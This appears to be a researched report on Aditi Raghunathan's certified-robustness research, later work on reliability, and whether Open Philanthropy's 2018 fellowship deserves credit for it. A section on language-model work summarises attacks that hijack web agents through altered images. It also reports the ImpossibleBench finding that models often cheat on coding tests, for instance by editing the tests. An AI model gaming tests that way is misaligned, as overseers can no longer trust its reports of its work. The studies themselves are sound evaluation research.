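| Convolutional network | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy: SDP | Certified accuracy: LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 10,000 units, ε = 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
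| CIFAR-10, about 10,000 units, ε = 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 20,000 units, ε = 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

Certifying a single image could take three hours on a graphics processor. The gap between the SDP and PGD was much wider on the largest network, at 31 percentage points, and it widened further in early tests on even larger ones. The bounds became looser as networks grew, so memory was no longer the only obstacle.

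This fits Zhang's finding that the SDP is usually loose for networks with several hidden layers. It can be loose even for a single unit. Zhang studied an attacker who makes the smallest change to an input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. For one ReLU unit with an input of −1 and a target of 1, the SDP is exact if ρ is less than 0.5 or at least 1, and loose in between.

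Chiu and colleagues kept some of the SDP's precision with much less computation. Their method builds on bound propagation, which passes linear upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer, and uses an SDP argument to tighten those limits with one extra number per layer. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 units, it reached a certified accuracy of 63.5% and took about 73 seconds per image. The best existing bound propagation tools reached between 2.5% and 6.0%.

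That contrast applies to a different threat model, the ℓ2 ball, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ordinary bound propagation does badly there because it first encloses the ball in a box, and with n inputs the corners of the box are √n times as far from the center as the edge of the ball. Even a crude calculation based on the maximum amount each layer can stretch a change reached 47.5%. Under the ℓ∞ limits in the 2018 papers, the allowed inputs already form a box, so bound propagation does not have this weakness.

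α,β-CROWN, the program that won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, is also based on bound propagation. When a bound is too loose, the program splits the problem into cases, such as one with a hidden unit on and one with it off, and bounds each case separately. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters in the main track. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The largest network had 138 million parameters and classified photographs from ImageNet, a much harder dataset, but some of its test cases let the attacker change only one pixel. Competition scores count the cases that a tool solves within a time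 limit, so they do not measure certified error.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. They also had to tighten the rules for checking attacks because computers round their results, while many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Rounding can determine whether an attack succeeds when the input is very close to the boundary between two labels.

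### Real attackers

Even a perfect certificate may be of little use if real attackers do not limit themselves to small pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem must give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. This is hard to do for tiny pixel changes, because someone who controls an image can usually rotate it, crop it or send a different one.

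A limit on pixel changes can exclude effective attacks, such as rotating and shifting an image. In 2020 experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 94.6% of unaltered images, but on only 0.2% when the attacker could rotate them by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to about a tenth of their width.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had conceded in 2018 that such guarantees are sufficient but not necessary for safety. A system can be safe in practice without a certificate, since the certificate also rules out changes that no attacker would make. The main objection is that the guarantee is sufficient only against an attacker who stays within the limit. Raghunathan and her coauthors replied that the mathematics may carry over to other kinds of attack.

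Later work partly supports this reply. Interval arithmetic worked for changes to words as well as pixels. Dathathri and colleagues also applied their SDP to a network that generates images of digits from a short list of numbers. They certified that small changes to the list would not distort the image too much, and their method could certify changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could. Other researchers have used similar lists to represent changes in lighting or skin tone, which are closer to the changes a system encounters in use.

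In every case, though, someone had to define the allowed inputs in advance. This is easiest for small networks with narrow jobs, where a guarantee can be useful even without an attacker. The competition includes a collision-detection network for aircraft with 13,000 parameters, and networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. For the latter, one property to prove is that the estimate only rises or only falls as certain inputs increase. Dathathri and colleagues also suggested certifying small controllers in safety-critical equipment, and acknowledged that their method could not handle the leading models of the time.

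General-purpose language models are much harder to fit into this framework. Rando and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that attacks on these models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than the earlier problems, and that progress was slow even on small perturbations. Unlike a digit classifier, which has one task and one right answer for each image, a language model has no single task to secure, and its users can type whatever they like. The BERT certificates avoided this difficulty by covering only text classification, with a fixed list of substitutes for each word. For open-ended conversation, nobody can prove that all allowed inputs are safe without first defining which inputs are allowed and which answers are unsafe. Until someone does, researchers have to test defenses by searching for attacks, and, as in 2018, failing to find one does not prove that a defense is secure.

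## From Stanford to Carnegie Mellon: career, later grants and what the fellowship can be credited with

Raghunathan finished her PhD in 2021. Her thesis, *Adversarially robust machine learning with guarantees* (2021), won Stanford's Arthur Samuel Best Thesis Award. By then her research had moved well beyond certificates. Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2021) announced a March seminar in which she would focus on the role of data in adversarial examples and in spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a classifier might recognize cows by the grass around them.

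After a postdoctoral position at Berkeley AI Research, Raghunathan became an assistant professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, with a planned start in fall 2022. She leads the university's AI Reliability Lab. In 2026 she was one of 126 early-career scholars in the United States and Canada to receive a Sloan Research Fellowship, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows*.

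Open Philanthropy paid for research by Raghunathan or her advisor at all three universities, and it was not the only funder:

| Date | Funding | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 to July 2021 | Open Philanthropy grant to Liang's group | $1,337,600 | Liang and about three graduate students |
| May 2018 | Open Phil AI Fellowship | no individual figure | Raghunathan's PhD |
| 2019 or earlier | Google PhD fellowship | no figure found | Raghunathan's PhD |
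| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy grant to Berkeley | $87,829 | Postdoctoral research on adversarial robustness |
| July 2022 | Open Philanthropy grant to Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 over three years | Research on adversarial examples |
| 2022 | AI2050 Early Career Fellowship | no figure found | AI systems that work in a wide range of conditions |

The figure for Liang's group comes from Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*. The table gives the Berkeley amount as Open Philanthropy revised it in July 2023. The month of the Carnegie Mellon grant comes from Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records. The two later grants for Raghunathan's own research total $431,064. AI2050 is a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*, a speaker biography from a machine learning conference, also lists Apple and Google as funders of the Carnegie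 Mellon group.

### Raghunathan on why models fail

In a 2023 interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Raghunathan traced many failures to the standard machine learning assumption that a model will meet the same kind of data in use as it did in training. The data often differ in practice, a problem known as distribution shift, and adversarial examples are one of many cases. Small stickers can make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but a medical model can also fail without an attacker because a new hospital has slightly different equipment.

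Raghunathan used "robustness" to mean performing well under such changes, including when a user rephrases a question. She treated reliability as broader, since a reliable model must also get facts right and avoid bias and toxic content. However, she called the distinctions "blurry".

Developers usually correct a language model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little more on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data. Raghunathan called the model's sensitivity to this data both a feature and a bug. Developers need it to correct the model, but the model may specialize too much in the new data and lose earlier abilities. In a later profile, Schmidt Sciences' *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?*, she added that models find "shortcuts" through their tasks, and that "we do not have a very good way of actually updating these models".

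By April 2026, Raghunathan was arguing that developers should build reliability into models during training. The abstract of a Princeton University talk, *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale* (2026), attributes the failure of later repairs to the way standard training mixes everything a model learns in the same neurons. Her group's alternative, Memorization Sinks, separates what a model memorizes from what it learns in general, so that developers can remove memorized material later. This approach somewhat resembles the January 2018 certificates, which worked well only on networks trained for them.

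Agreement-on-the-Line, another method in the talk, estimates a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. Researchers take many models and measure how often each pair gives the same answer on familiar data and on the new data. Plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the two rates often fall along a straight line, and the models' accuracies on the two kinds of data fall along nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so researchers can find the line from agreement and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on familiar data. Unlike a certificate, the estimate can be wrong, because the pattern may not hold everywhere. But it can be applied to changes in the data that nobody has described mathematically, which a certificate can't cover.

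### Recent work on language models

The group still studies small changes to images, now as a way to attack agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as clicking on a web page. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), which Raghunathan co-wrote, describes 200 handmade attack tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment for web agents. In each task, an attacker tries to make the agent pursue a specific goal. The attacker may change only one image, covering less than 5% of the page, and by too little for a person to notice. These attacks hijacked agents built on leading models of the time in up to 67% of attempts, without access to the models' internals.

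These attacks partly answer the objection that tiny pixel changes do not correspond to any real threat. Someone who posts a product photo on a shopping site controls one image on the page, and an agent that misreads it may do something harmful on a user's behalf. But the same person could write misleading text in the product description, so protecting the agent against altered pixels would stop only some of the attacks.

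The researchers also represented each agent as a graph of components that pass information to one another, and traced the attacker's influence through it. Some agents review their own attempts or compare several courses of action before choosing one. These steps usually improve performance, but the researchers found that they can also create new weaknesses. For instance, an attacker can fool a component that scores possible actions into giving the harmful action the best score.

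*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, studies failures that can occur without an attacker. Programmers often check code by running tests that compare its output with the expected answer. An AI model can pass such tests without doing what the instructions ask, for example by editing the tests. *ImpossibleBench* measures how often this happens by making the tests contradict the instructions. The instructions might ask for a program that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A program that follows the instructions would fail that test, so a model that passes it must have cheated.

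Leading models in 2025 frequently cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more, though newer models may behave differently. Like a PGD attack, the measure gives only a lower bound, because a model that fails an impossible task may have been honest or may have tried to cheat and failed. On the other hand, a model might cheat more on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones, where it can succeed honestly.

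Another line of work concerns models that fail to use information that users give them. Schmidt Sciences describes a study in which a widely used language model became less likely to rely on new information it was given, even as its benchmark scores rose. A lawyer who pasted in a new rule might then get an answer based on the old one. Developers could check for this by regularly giving a model information that conflicts with what it learned in training and recording which its answers reflect. ML Anthology's list of Raghunathan's publications includes a 2025 paper on how fine-tuning affects this behavior and a 2026 paper on monitoring fine-tuned models through their weights.

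Little of this work produces certificates. In *Aditi Raghunathan*, Schmidt Sciences still describes the aim of her AI2050 project as systems "guaranteed to work on a wide range of conditions", but her recent papers on language models are mostly about measuring failures and looking for their causes. This focus is consistent with the limits that researchers had met in certifying general-purpose models.

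### Who paid for the certificates

The fellowship can't have led to the first certificate paper, which came out in January 2018, four months before the award. It probably didn't lead to the second either. That paper came out in November 2018, but it was written for that December's NeurIPS conference, which had closed to submissions in May, the month of the award.

The acknowledgments also support this. In the November paper, Raghunathan and colleagues thanked the Future of Life Institute for a research award and Open Philanthropy for a "Project Award", without saying which grant they meant. The 2019 paper on unlabeled data lists an "Open Philanthropy Project Award" as support for Liang, and the "Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship" and a Google fellowship as support for Raghunathan. The 2020 paper on the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy also lists the project award and the AI fellowship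 separately. The award in the November paper was most likely the grant to Liang's group.

If so, Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for the certificates, but through its grant to Liang rather than the fellowship. That grant began in July 2017, a few months before the first version of the January paper, and Liang's proposed topics included both adversarial attacks and verification. Open Philanthropy had asked him to describe the problems he already planned to work on, so it did not choose the direction. It disagreed with him about which problems were most promising, but kept the agenda fairly open rather than settle the disagreement first. It is unconfirmed whether Raghunathan was one of the graduate students on that grant.

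The case for crediting the fellowship is stronger for the four later papers that acknowledge it. But all four also acknowledge the Google fellowship, and Liang's grant ran until July 2021. Without the Open Phil AI Fellowship, one of these two sources would probably have covered Raghunathan's costs. In that case, the fellowship may mainly have freed money for another student, and its benefits would appear in that student's career rather than in hers.

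Her later success is also weak evidence that the fellowship helped, because Open Philanthropy chose people who were already likely to succeed. Raghunathan had already published the first certificate paper when the funder chose her. A fairer test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection, but no such comparison has been found.

### What the fellowship may have added

A student on a fellowship depends less on an advisor's grants, which can make it easier to change topics or work with other groups. Raghunathan widened her research after 2018, from certificates for images to work on text and the effects of training data. But her coauthors on these subjects had other funding, so the work did not depend on this fellowship. No statement by Raghunathan about how the fellowship affected her choices has been found, nor any account by the 2018 fellows of what they gained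 from the gatherings.

The fellowship's clearest possible effect is on the later grants. Open Philanthropy supported Raghunathan again within months of the PhD and once more at Carnegie Mellon, and it may have found it easier to fund someone it already knew. But that relationship could have started before the fellowship. Dewey investigated both the grant to Liang's group and the first class of fellows, and Open Philanthropy had planned to talk with Liang about the research up to once a month.

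Open Philanthropy also made similar grants to researchers who were not in the 2018 class. It gave Stanford $330,792 over three years for early-career research by Dimitris Tsipras on adversarial robustness. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, it gave USC $320,000 over three years for work by Robin Jia, who had led the 2019 research on word substitutions with Raghunathan. Jia's grant came in August 2021, the same month as Raghunathan's grant at Berkeley. These two grants and Tsipras's each ran for three years and were worth between about $107,000 and $114,000 a year.

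These cases show that a young robustness researcher could receive such a grant without having been a 2018 fellow. The fellowship may still have made Raghunathan's grants more likely or brought them sooner. For Jia and Raghunathan, having worked with Liang may have mattered as much.

The fellowship may also have helped Raghunathan with other funders by being on her résumé. Schmidt Sciences' biography of her lists it among her honors, next to the thesis award and the Google fellowship. Any such benefit is hard to measure, especially because she received several honors in the same period. By 2026, her biography for the Princeton University talk mentioned only "multiple PhD fellowships".

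Judging the funder's whole program also raises the problem of double counting. One goal of the grant to Liang's group was to build "a pipeline for younger researchers", and Open Philanthropy planned to consider how well this had worked when deciding whether to renew the grant. Raghunathan, a student of Liang's who became a professor in the field, would count as a success for both that grant and the fellowship.

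### Criticism and the other 2018 fellows

No formal evaluation of the fellowship has been found, but a short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows what one would have to settle. A critic had described the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers and argued that safety-minded PhD students elsewhere were not much weaker on average. Catherine, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI program, said at the start that she would not set out the full case for the program. She replied that the fellows were mostly not "AI safety" researchers and that the claim about averages needed much more evidence. The critic answered that the case for funding them must then be quite different.

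The critic's last point is reasonable. If most fellows did not work on safety, counting safety papers would be the wrong way to judge the program. Its benefit would have to come from something else, such as giving capable researchers a lasting interest in AI's long-term effects. That is closer to what the fellowship asked of applicants, but harder to observe.

The first class fits Catherine's description. In the 2018 announcement, Open Philanthropy described three of the seven fellows as working on subjects close to safety. They were Raghunathan; Felix Berkenkamp, who studied how robots could learn in uncertain surroundings with theoretical safety guarantees; and Ruth Fong, who studied how to explain what neural networks represent internally. Jon Gauthier built models of how people learn and understand language, partly to set better objectives for AI systems. The other three worked mainly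 on making AI more capable. Chris Maddison developed mathematical tools for larger and more flexible models, Michael Janner wanted machines to solve problems as flexibly as people do, and Noam Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top human players at no-limit poker.

At least two of the other 2018 fellows also went on to prominent positions in different parts of the field. Maddison became a professor at the University of Toronto. Brown joined OpenAI and helped develop models that reason at length before they answer. The current work of Berkenkamp, Fong, Gauthier and Janner is unconfirmed.

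Brown's career is the hardest to judge against the funder's aims. Models that reason better are more useful, but they may also hasten the risks Open Philanthropy worried about. A former fellow at a leading AI company might be well placed to reduce those risks, and the fellowship's broad mandate let each fellow decide which work would help most. Raghunathan's career is easier to match with the funder's stated interests, but she was already working on reliability when the fellowship began.
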